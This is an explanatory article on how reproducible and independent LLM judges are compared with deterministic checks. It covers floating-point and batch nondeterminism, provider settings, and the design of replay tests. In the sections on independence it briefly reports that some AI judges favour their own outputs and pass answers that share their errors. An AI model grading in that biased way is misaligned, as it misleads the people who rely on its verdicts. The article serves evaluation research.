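# Reproducibility and Independence of LLM Judges Compared with Deterministic Checks

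## Two ways to grade text and two questions to ask of each

A large language model (LLM) is a program that, after training on a very large body of text, writes new text one small piece at a time. Measuring how well a model writes, reasons or follows instructions requires grading its answers, often thousands at once. People are slow and expensive graders at that scale, so two kinds of automatic grader do much of the grading. A deterministic check is a fixed program that computes a verdict from the text by rule, without using a language model when it runs. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to give a verdict on a text. The verdict is the grader's final output, which can be pass or fail, a score, or a choice of the better of two answers. The generator is the model that wrote the text, and sometimes the same model is also the judge.

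Two questions apply to either kind of grader. The first is whether it gives the same verdict when it runs again on the same text. The second is whether its errors are independent of the generator's, since a grader that shares the generator's errors will pass the wrong answers they produce.

### Three small examples

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts for comparing models. The prompts are built around 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify. One type forbids commas anywhere in the answer. Its check searches the text for a comma and fails the answer if it finds one. Any answer without commas passes, even if it is nonsense.

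Mathematics benchmarks often use a check that is nearly as simple. Each question has a known numerical answer, called the key, and a program compares it with the last number in the generator's response. If the key is 42 and the response ends with "so the total is 42", the verdict is a pass, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used open-ended requests, such as one for an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii. They considered it extremely hard to write a rule-based program to grade the answers, so they used language models as judges. The judge receives the request and two posts, A and B, and picks the better one or declares a tie.

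Some questions suit either kind of grader. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) converted IFEval's instructions, including the ban on commas, into yes-or-no questions for a judge, so that they could use the program's results to find the judge's errors. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that a word counter can check whether an answer stays under 400 words, but the finished text doesn't show whether a model followed an instruction to read each file individually. Neither a program nor a judge can check that instruction if it receives only the finished text.

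### The forms of a judge's task

The blog-post example is a pairwise comparison. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred, so many benchmarks compare every model with one fixed baseline instead. Many judges also tend to prefer whichever answer comes first, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

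A judge can also score a single answer. With a typical prompt, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge reasons step by step and then gives an integer rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Scoring needs no second answer, but Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

The newest common form is the rubric item, a single criterion that the answer either meets or does not. HealthBench, a benchmark for medical chat assistants, has 48,562 rubric items for 5,000 cases. Pombal and colleagues note that rubric items avoid the problems of answer order and of what a 7 out of 10 means.

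Any of these prompts can include a reference answer, which makes the judge more like the number check. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4, then a leading model, on ten maths questions, showing it the two answers to each question in both orders. GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases with the plain prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution. It could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers in the prompt had misled it.

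Three benchmarks that use judges recur throughout the research:

- MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding, and a judge either scores each answer or compares two.
- AlpacaEval, to which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, added a correction for the judge's bias towards long answers, uses a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline's, and reports a win rate.
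- Arena-Hard, from Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, takes 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, and a judge rates its preference between each answer and a baseline's on a five-point scale, once in each order.

### Tokens, temperature and greedy decoding

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts those scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z_i*, its probability is

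p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new scores for the next position.

Suppose a judge must write "A" or "B" as its verdict. A has a score of 2, B has a score of 1, and every other token has a negligible probability. At a temperature of 1, A has a probability of 73%, so about one run in four would return B. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises A's probability to 88%, and raising it to 2 reduces A's probability to 62%. If the judge writes its reasoning before the verdict, the software samples hundreds of tokens this way, and an early difference in wording can lead to a different conclusion.

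The formula is undefined at *T* = 0 because it would divide by zero. Software therefore treats temperature zero as an instruction to always take the most probable token, which is known as greedy decoding. This removes the random draw, so in theory the same judge with the same input should produce the same text on every run.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, ran a judge at temperature 1.0, the API default. People who want stable verdicts usually set the temperature to zero and pin the judge, meaning they request one fixed version of the model. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, did both and found that some verdicts still changed from run to run. Engineers usually attribute this to how shared servers carry out the arithmetic.

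### Five properties that come apart

Calling a grader "reliable" can mean that it is deterministic, repeatable, reproducible, valid or independent. These are different properties, and a grader can have one but lack another.

A procedure is deterministic if its complete input fixes its output. A grader is repeatable if we observe the same verdict when we run it again on the same text with the same setup. A judge at temperature 1 is not deterministic, but it may well pick an excellent blog post over gibberish in all of 100 runs. A deterministic program can also give different verdicts on the same text. For example, if a program checks whether the delivery date in an email is in the future, its input includes the current time, so an email that passes today will fail once that date has passed.

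Reproducibility is a stricter standard than repeatability. The distinction comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The field's international vocabulary (JCGM, 2012) uses "repeatability" for measurements made with the same procedure, operators, instrument and location over a short time, and "reproducibility" for measurements made with different locations, operators and instruments. A grader's verdict is reproducible if other people get the same verdict later, or on other hardware, software or model versions. Usage of these terms varies, and the Association for Computing Machinery swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" results in 2020 to match other sciences (ACM, *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020).

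A judge can be repeatable over an afternoon but impossible to reproduce a year later because the company hosting it has withdrawn that version. Ayyagari set out to compare two versions of Google's Gemini Pro as judges, but the older one became unavailable on the platform during the study. The comma check doesn't carry this risk because anyone can rebuild it from a one-sentence description.

A verdict can be deterministic, repeatable and reproducible without being valid, meaning right about the quality it is meant to measure. A check that always returns "pass" has the first three properties but is worthless. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare such a grader to a thermometer welded to one reading, and they measured how close real judges come to it. They edited scientific claims by changing either only the style or how far the claim went beyond its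 evidence, for instance from "may improve performance in this basin" to an improvement in all basins. Across seven judges, with the cut-off between verdicts set so that harmless edits rarely changed the verdict, it stayed the same after 94.5% of the stylistic edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. The study tested altered inputs rather than repeated runs, but it also shows that steady verdicts aren't necessarily accurate.

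Reproducible errors can also come from the question put to the judge. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a case in which researchers wanted to count false assertions by AI agents working in a team. The judge's question covered any statement incompatible with the facts, so when an agent reported a teammate's mistake, the judge counted the mistake against that agent. Labels from three capable judges led to the same wrong result when the researchers scored them in the original way.

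Metrologists distinguish random error, which varies unpredictably between repeated measurements, from systematic error, which stays constant or varies predictably. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) applies this distinction to LLM judges, treating random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. Running a judge many times and averaging the results reduces the random error but not the systematic error.

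Finding a judge's systematic errors requires knowing the right answers. Zhu built 210 short science answers with known contents and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, mark each against a ten-item checklist. In the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge credited an absent item 10.4% of the time and missed a present one 0.1% of the time, so it was clearly lenient. A standard statistic of internal consistency did not detect this, because it was nearly the same for the judge's verdicts (0.5223) as for error-free ones (0.5231).

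Grading can also be valid without being fully reproducible. A careful human grader may nearly always be right and still mark the same borderline essay differently on different days. Zhou and colleagues cited the lack of objective reproducibility as one reason for replacing human graders with programs.

Independence, the last property, concerns two or more graders, or a grader and a generator. Errors are independent if, given the true answer, one model's error makes another's no more or less likely. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 10% of items. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 1% of items. If they fail on the same items, both are wrong on 10%, and the second judge adds nothing, even though each is 90% accurate. A coin flip's errors are independent of any judge's, but it is useless as a grader. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore measures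 validity and independence separately, using accuracy and related statistics for validity and the correlation between judges' errors for independence.

The careful human grader may do well on independence despite the borderline essays, because a person's mistakes need not coincide with a language model's. In the number example, the key is similarly independent if it did not come from the same model as the answer, so a generator that makes an arithmetical mistake will fail the check. A judge without the key may make the same mistake and pass the answer, possibly on every run. Some judges also favour their own output, which is another way their errors can coincide with the generator's.

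### Who relies on the verdicts

Leaderboards rank models by these verdicts, and developers cite the rankings when they release a model. Verdicts also shape models through reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a higher numerical reward. The grader supplies that reward, and *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025) describes a model whose training used IFEval's own checker in this way. Chehbouni and colleagues list data annotation and safety alignment as further uses for judges. Various kinds of automated evaluation inform release decisions too. Anthropic published the result of an automated alignment assessment, which tests for behaviour such as deception, when it released its Mythos 5 model in June 2026. For the later Claude Fable 5.1, it cited evaluation results to explain its choice of safeguards, and described one of the judgements behind that choice as uncertain.

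A single verdict hardly matters in a ranking, but many other uses depend on individual verdicts. In a ranking, one changed result among 500 prompts moves a win rate by 0.2 percentage points, and random errors in both directions largely cancel. The reward in *AM-Thinking-v1*, by contrast, is 1 if the response follows every instruction in the prompt and 0 otherwise. If a prompt asks for at least three bullet points and fewer than 100 words, a response that does both still gets 0 if the word count is judged incorrectly. Zhu considers a deployment gate, where the judge's score decides whether a response passes. With pass marks between four and seven items out of ten, the judge made the wrong decision for 4% to 10% of responses.

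Even on leaderboards, the average can hide where verdicts are unreliable. Ayyagari observes that verdicts are least consistent when two answers are of similar quality, and these close calls determine the order of neighbouring models in a ranking. The problem is worse in safety testing. If one of 10,000 transcripts contains a dangerous action, a grader that misses only that one is still 99.99% accurate, but the evaluation reports no dangerous actions.

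## Why a model can change its answer with sampling switched off

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the scores it compares can still change slightly from run to run. A language model computes each score by multiplying and adding many rounded values, and the result depends on the order of the additions. On a shared server, that order depends partly on how many other requests arrive at the same time. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can decide which one the model writes.

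### The order of addition

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4, whose exact sum is 1012. Working from left to right, it gets 1004 and rounds it to 1000. The next two additions go the same way, so the total is 1000. If the machine adds the numbers in pairs instead, it gets 1000 from the first pair and 8 from the second, which add up to 1008 and round to 1010.

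Real hardware keeps more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. Their exact sum is zero, but the additions produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 7 binary digits for the fractional part of a number. Between 8 and 16, it can store only values that are 8/2⁷ = 0.0625 apart. The 32-bit format FP32 has 23 such digits, so its values in that range are about a millionth apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bfloat16, adding the two small numbers together and then adding 1 gives about 1.0078, while adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives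 exactly 1. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

These gaps can change a verdict. Suppose a judge's scores for "A" and "B" are both about 12.03, close to halfway between the storable values 12 and 12.0625. In one run, A's score falls just above the halfway point and rounds up, while B's falls just below it and rounds down, so the verdict is A. In another run, the additions happen in a different order, the two scores swap sides, and the verdict is B. At a temperature of 1, the winner would have had a probability of only about 52% in either run. Greedy decoding returns only the winner, so the output doesn't show how close the decision was.

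Yuan and colleagues give an example in which two runs of a model diverged when choosing between "know" and "have". In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in the other, "have" led with 46.65% to 46.64% for "know". The lead in the first run corresponds to a score difference of 0.125, or two steps of 0.0625. Rounding errors of this size would not change the answer of a judge that scores A at 2 and B at 1.

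### How other people's requests get involved

Language models mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Programs called kernels carry out each operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. To keep the GPU busy, a server processes many users' requests together as a batch. It adds new requests and removes finished ones after every token, so the batch size keeps changing.

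Kernels change how they divide up work depending on the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a kernel that uses two processors to add four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, for each request. For one request, the kernel splits the sum to keep both processors busy, and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). For four requests, both processors have enough to do, so each adds up whole requests from left to right. If the numbers are 1000, 4, 4 and 4, and every sum is rounded to three significant digits, the same request would get 1010 on a quiet server and 1000 on a busy one.

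A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on which other requests share its batch. Most standard kernels are not batch-invariant. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a single row of numbers by a large matrix, then repeated the multiplication with that row in a batch of 2,048. The results for the row differed by up to 1,669. Each result was a sum of 4,096 products, each of which could be as large as a million. Repeating the test gives the same discrepancy every time.

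The way a server divides up a single request can also change the answer. Servers often process a long prompt in chunks, and they may reuse stored results from an earlier prompt that began with the same words. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, which is about an open-source program for serving language models, describes two 6,000-token prompts on a server that handles 8,192 tokens at a time. The first chunk holds all of the first prompt but only part of the second, so where the server cuts the second prompt depends on the length of the first. Judges may be especially exposed to the reuse of stored results, since their prompts often begin with the same long instructions.

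### Why random finishing order is not the explanation

A common explanation is that the GPU's parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order, and the chip adds their results in whatever order they arrive. Yuan and colleagues gave this explanation, describing the order of the additions as "determined by thread scheduling".

Some GPU operations do work this way, notably the atomic add, in which each processor adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. But Thinking Machines Lab points out that a typical forward pass, the computation that turns the text so far into scores for the next token, contains no atomic adds. Programmers have found ways to avoid them with little loss of speed. The company's researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result, bit for bit, every time. That test involved rounding and parallel threads, so the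 two together aren't enough to cause the variation.

The forward pass can therefore be deterministic for the server but not for the user. If the same requests arrive in the same batches, the server produces the same outputs. But a user controls only one of those requests and can't see the others. The output can depend on other people's traffic, just as the result of a check on an email's delivery date can depend on the current time. Thinking Machines Lab notes that servers using CPUs or Google's TPU chips instead of GPUs have the same problem.

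The experiments by Yuan and colleagues fit this explanation at least as well as the one they give. They changed the batch size, the number of GPUs and the type of GPU, all of which can alter the order of additions even if the order in which threads finish isn't random.

### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on whole texts by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

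All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. The model then gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other 8. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout.

Both versions of the birthplace are correct, and a judge's reasoning can likewise vary in wording without changing its verdict. We therefore can't infer from the 80 texts how often verdicts change. The experiment does establish the cause of the variation in this model, because replacing the kernels removed all of it.

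Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time through Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, then repeated them on a server where requests shared batches. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. But after the first differing token, most pairs had almost nothing in common, because the model bases each new token on everything it has already written.

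### Long reasoning and numerical precision

Rounding can change only one token when a judge writes just "A" or "B", but it can change any of hundreds or thousands when the judge reasons first. If rounding had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing each token, it would change a one-token answer 0.1% of the time and at least one token of a 1,000-token answer 63% of the time. Real tokens vary widely in how close the top candidates are in probability, but the risk still grows with length. Yuan and colleagues also found that reasoning models often have only a small gap between their two most probable tokens.

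*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the machine learning conference NeurIPS, tested two reasoning models and two others at temperature zero. The researchers ran each model in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They repeated the tests in bfloat16, FP32 and FP16, a 16-bit format with 10 fraction bits.

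In bfloat16, more than 90% of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to the MATH500 mathematics problems diverged somewhere across the configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Most of these differences had little effect on the overall score, whose standard deviation in bfloat16 was about one percentage point.

The most quoted result is a 9% variation in accuracy for the same model on AIME'24, a mathematics competition. This figure is the standard deviation across the 12 configurations, so the best and worst must have differed by at least 17 percentage points. However, AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each one changes accuracy by 3.3 points. In FP32 the standard deviation was zero. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write long reasoning, the standard deviation was only 1.7% even in bfloat16.

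Answer lengths varied even more. On AIME'24, the typical spread in answer length was about 9,200 tokens for the reasoning model and about 210 for Qwen2.5, although the reasoning models could also write up to 16 times as much.

FP32 doubles both memory use and running time compared with bfloat16. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores most of the model in bfloat16 but calculates in FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged with it. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 to anyone who reports a single greedy run. Where there is enough computing power, they suggest sampling several times at a temperature above zero and reporting the average with error bars.

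Higher precision makes near-ties rarer but doesn't keep the order of addition constant. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested LayerCast's matrix multiplications on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, using seven combinations of matrix size and number format. No combination produced identical numbers on all three GPUs. The differences were about 10,000 times smaller than bfloat16's rounding errors, which is why the text usually came out the same.

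### Expert routing

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to only a few of many smaller networks, called experts. If each expert can handle only a limited number of tokens at a time, tokens in the same batch may compete for places, which could be another way for one user's request to affect another's. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) describes designs in which a token can lose its place to another and go through no expert at all. In *OpenMoE* (2024), once earlier tokens have filled an expert, the model drops later tokens routed to it.

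Competition between tokens for experts would change a result even if the arithmetic were exact, and batch-invariant kernels alone would not prevent it. Some recent methods for speeding up these models deliberately make routing depend on the batch. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) allows tokens to go to other experts on the same GPU when their chosen expert is full. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) first assigns each token a minimum set of its own preferred experts, then lets it use others that the rest of the batch has already activated.

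It isn't publicly known whether the main commercial services use such methods, so expert routing remains a hypothesis for them. Expert routing isn't needed to explain the Feynman experiment, where changing the kernels was enough to make all 1,000 answers identical even though the model, Qwen3-235B, is a mixture of experts.

### Making the arithmetic independent of the batch

Thinking Machines Lab's fix is to make each kernel add a request's numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. Only operations that add up many numbers need changing, and a standard language model has three kinds:

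- Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, using the average of their squares. The fixed version always computes this average on a single processor core. With a small batch some cores sit idle, but the operation is quick anyway.
- Matrix multiplication normally uses different block sizes for different batches, and for small ones it may split each sum across several cores. The fixed version uses one set of block sizes for everything and never splits the sums, which makes it about 20% slower than NVIDIA's own library.
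- Attention combines information from all the earlier tokens in the text. There can be so many that splitting the sum is unavoidable, and kernels usually choose the number of pieces according to how many cores are free. The fixed version sets the size of each piece instead. It might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is. It also arranges stored and new tokens in the same way, so that reusing earlier results doesn't change the order.

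The company timed deterministic generation on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than the one in the Feynman experiment. Generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the default settings of vLLM, another open-source program for serving models. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and one with an improved attention kernel took 42 seconds.

Other measurements of batch-invariant kernels range from a modest slowdown to a severe one:

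| Source | What was measured | Standard | Batch-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Time for 1,000 short answers | 26 s | 42 s |
| LMSYS | Average time for three workloads, relative to standard | 100% | 134% |
| Gond and colleagues | Output with 11 simultaneous requests | 931 tokens/s | 415 tokens/s |
| Zhao and colleagues | Time to add one token to each of 32 answers | 19.4 ms | 88.4 ms |

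The models, hardware and workloads differ, so the table is not a ranking. In the test by Gond and colleagues, only one of the 11 requests needed a deterministic answer, but all 11 slowed down because they shared a batch.

LLM-42 generates text with the usual fast kernels, then recomputes recent tokens in batches of a fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Requests that don't need determinism skip the procedure, so it would suit a server that handles both ordinary chat and grading.

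Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, avoids most of the special kernels. It processes each prompt separately, then pads the batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant while the model generates text. This cut the time from the 88.4 milliseconds in the table to 32.6.

Both vLLM and SGLang now include deterministic modes, which are off by default. As of late 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels the vLLM mode beta. The developers have tested it on dozens of models, including the large mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. They warn that it may be slower but give no figure. The mode has also had faults on particular hardware. monishver11's *Investigating Flaky test_eagle_dp* describes a test that sometimes failed on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs with the mode on, although it passed on other hardware.

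SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* also covers sampling above temperature zero. Users can get the same answer every time by setting the same seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. When LMSYS tested the original version of this mode, 50 trials of the same prompt always produced the same text, while normal mode produced as many as 18 different texts. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it is slower.

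Batch invariance makes a judge repeatable but not fully reproducible. Different generations of GPU add numbers differently inside their matrix-multiplication circuits, so a batch-invariant judge can still change its verdict when it runs on a different generation. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that avoid those circuits and fix the order of every addition. The kernels gave identical results for the model's matrix multiplications on all three GPU generations tested, and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

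Apparent hardware differences can also come from something as simple as the date in the prompt. The standard prompt template for Meta's Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so the prompt changed when tests ran past midnight. In one comparison between GPUs, the date change alone made the outputs differ for up to 37.6% of prompts.

### What the providers promise

Most people who use a commercial model as a judge can't choose its kernels, so they depend on what the provider offers. None of the main providers' documentation covered here guarantees identical outputs. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says that Chat Completions is non-deterministic by default and that users can set a seed to get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs. Responses also include a system fingerprint, a code that changes when OpenAI updates the model or its servers. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* warns of a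 small chance that responses will differ even if the seed, settings and fingerprint all match.

*Reproducible output*, from Microsoft, is less optimistic about the OpenAI models the company hosts. It describes some variation under these conditions as "not uncommon" and says that allowing longer responses generally makes them less deterministic, as expected if rounding causes the variation. For Google's models, the reference pages of LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, describe repeating a response with a fixed seed as best effort, not guaranteed.

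A seed controls the random draws but not the rounding of the scores, so it can't guarantee identical text on its own. OpenAI may also be phasing it out. In the company's forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reported that the older Chat Completions interface marked the setting as deprecated and the newer Responses interface lacked it.

Temperature settings are disappearing too. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, another thread on the forum, a developer posted an error showing that the model rejected a temperature of 0.1 and accepted only the default of 1.

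Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature as removed from the API version released on October 21, 2026, so any request that includes it fails. Earlier versions still work, but they reject any temperature other than the default for Claude Opus 4.7 and all later models, including Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2. A few older models, such as Haiku 4.5, which Zhu used as a judge, still accept the setting through those earlier versions. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the company's latest programming libraries use the October version by default, so updating a library can break a grading script that sets the temperature to zero.

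OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature as ignored for Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher could request temperature zero there, receive a normal answer with no error to alert them, and report that the judge used greedy decoding when it was sampling.

Some new models also reason before every answer. Users of Claude Opus 5.5 can reduce the amount of reasoning but can't switch it off (Anthropic, *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*). A judge that gives a one-word verdict may therefore write a long text first, and sampling or rounding can change that text at many points. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) found that setting the temperature to zero reduced changes in judges' verdicts but didn't eliminate them, and these models don't allow that setting. Anyone who needs a model judge to return exactly the same text each time currently has to run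 an open-weight model in a deterministic mode and keep the hardware and software fixed.

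## How a replay test is designed and read

Replaying an evaluation can mean recalculating its results from stored verdicts or asking the judge for new verdicts on the same texts. Suppose a judge passed 310 of 500 essays last month. Counting the stored verdicts again will give 310, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how stable the judge is. To measure that, we have to run the judge on the same essays again, and this time it might pass only 297.

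### Stored verdicts and new ones

Stored verdicts let anyone check a published result without paying for new model calls. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) comes with a log of every model call, which is enough to regenerate its numbers. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of how to tell whether a judge or the system it grades has changed, also runs its experiments on stored scores. Collecting those scores again from a later version of the judge would give different numbers, according to the paper.

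Sometimes only the stored outputs remain. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, measured how consistently eight models extracted the structure of a prompt, which is not a judging task. Within ten weeks, the hosting service had withdrawn four of the models. Others can still check the analysis because Sarkar kept 293 raw outputs, but nobody can repeat the full measurement.

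Some systems need to reuse a stored verdict. *TOKI* (Wang, 2026) considers AI agents whose memory can contain conflicting facts, such as two different medicines for the same patient. A judge chooses which fact to keep, and it may choose differently if the system asks again. Wang proves that, within a formal model of these memory databases, replay is consistent only if the system logs each verdict under a key and then looks it up instead of asking the judge again. The records are then consistent even if the first verdict was one the judge would rarely repeat.

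A replay does not test the judge if the answers come from a response cache, which stores earlier answers and returns them for repeated requests without running the model. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes an analysis pipeline with such a cache. It looks up each answer by a hash, a short code computed from the prompt, model name, input and output format. If none of these has changed, the output is identical to the last byte, so even a model that answered at random would look perfectly repeatable. The researchers tested stability separately, with an empty cache.

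In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a judge graded 82 items twice, and the researchers bypassed the cache the second time. The verdicts matched on 71 items. With the cache on, they would have matched on all 82.

Providers may have their own caches, which Ayyagari did not switch off. Some verdicts changed between runs, so a cache can't have answered every request, but it may have answered some. The measured flip rates are therefore lower bounds. Comparisons between judges could also be misleading if caching answered more requests for one judge than another.

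### Running the judge again

A test of the judge itself has six steps:

1. Save the generator's texts and use the same files in every run. If the generator wrote new answers each time, its variation would mix with the judge's. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for running judges, stores the answers on disk for reuse.
2. Fix every part of the judge. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) lists the model checkpoint, chat template, rubric, decoder, parser and serving software, and counts a change in any of them as a new judge. The parser is the program that extracts the verdict from the judge's text.
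3. Switch off response caches in the grading program and, where possible, at the provider.
4. Run the judge *R* times on every item.
5. For each call, log the date, the model version that the server reports, the raw output, the parsed verdict, and hashes of the prompt and output.
6. Compare the verdicts item by item.

The prompt hashes show whether the input stayed the same. They would have revealed the changing date in Llama's prompt template, for example. The output hashes show which runs produced identical text.

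It's better to run the whole set ten times than to send each item ten times in a row. Server load can affect the result, so ten calls in the same quiet minute may agree more often than ten calls spread over a week.

The model version needs checking because a name ending in "latest" can point to a new model at any time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used such a name for one grader and did not record which version answered in its main runs. A separate stability study on the same day did record the version, and it was the same for all 2,250 requests.

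Parsing can also fail. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of one judge's responses contained no readable verdict, apparently because the judge started repeating itself and reached the output limit before giving one. Requiring a fixed output format removed almost all of these failures. A replay test should report missing verdicts separately, because dropping them could hide some of the judge's least stable items.

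A time limit can have a similar effect. Sarkar's program ended any call that took longer than 60 seconds and recorded it as a connection failure. An earlier version of the study described models from two companies as inaccessible, but Sarkar withdrew this finding because the time limit was the most likely explanation.

Comparing runs item by item matters because changes in opposite directions largely cancel in the total. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual lists, had a judge score three models' answers five times at a temperature of 0.7. Across the five runs, each model's overall score varied by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, but between 10% and 14% of the individual scores changed at least once.

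### One comparison for a deterministic check

A deterministic check needs much less testing. The tester runs it twice on the same files and compares the outputs byte for byte. If they match, further runs on that machine will rarely add anything. The tester then runs the check once in each of the other environments where people will use it and compares those outputs with the first.

A match can still miss differences that appear only under other conditions:

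- An updated library may change the rules. A word counter might treat "well-known" as one word before an update and two words afterwards.
- The locale, a computer's language and region setting, can affect how programs handle text. In Java, the standard function for converting text to lower case follows this setting by default. On a machine set to Turkish, "TITLE" becomes "tıtle", with a dotless i, so a search for "title" fails.
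- A time limit makes the verdict depend on the machine's speed. If a coding test allows ten seconds, a program that needs nine may pass on an idle machine and fail on a busy one.

Two runs in quick succession on one idle machine would match in all three cases. The log should therefore record the library versions, locale and time limits.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is unanimity, the share of items that get the same verdict in all *R* runs:

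U = (number of items with *R* identical verdicts) / (number of items)

Unanimity treats an item that changed once in ten runs the same as one that changed five times. The flip rate separates them by comparing every pair of runs. There are R(R − 1)/2 pairs, so ten runs make 45. If the judge returns A in *a* runs and B in the rest, the share of pairs that disagree on item *i* is

f_i = a(R − a) / [R(R − 1)/2]

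The flip rate is the average of f_i over all items. If there are more than two possible verdicts, any pair with different verdicts counts as a disagreement.

Suppose a judge returns A seven times and B three times. Each A verdict differs from each B verdict, so 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 pairs of verdicts differ, or 47%.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, uses "flip rate" for something else, the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict:

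m_i = 1 − (number of runs with the most common verdict) / R

This minority share is 30% in the example. The table compares the measures for four possible results of ten runs:

| Verdicts | Unanimous | Pairs that disagree | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 A | Yes | 0 of 45 (0%) | 0% |
| 9 A, 1 B | No | 9 of 45 (20%) | 10% |
| 7 A, 3 B | No | 21 of 45 (47%) | 30% |
| 5 A, 5 B | No | 25 of 45 (56%) | 50% |

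When an item's verdict rarely changes, the pairwise flip rate is about twice the minority share. Comparing Yagubyan's figures directly with Ayyagari's therefore makes Yagubyan's judges look more stable than they were.

A flip rate of 4% could mean that every item changes occasionally or that a few items change often. Ayyagari distinguishes these cases by splitting the flip rate into two parts:

flip rate = w × c

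Here *w* is the share of items whose verdict changed at least once, and *c* is the average flip rate among those items. If 10% of items change verdict and 40% of the verdict pairs for those items disagree, the overall flip rate is 4%.

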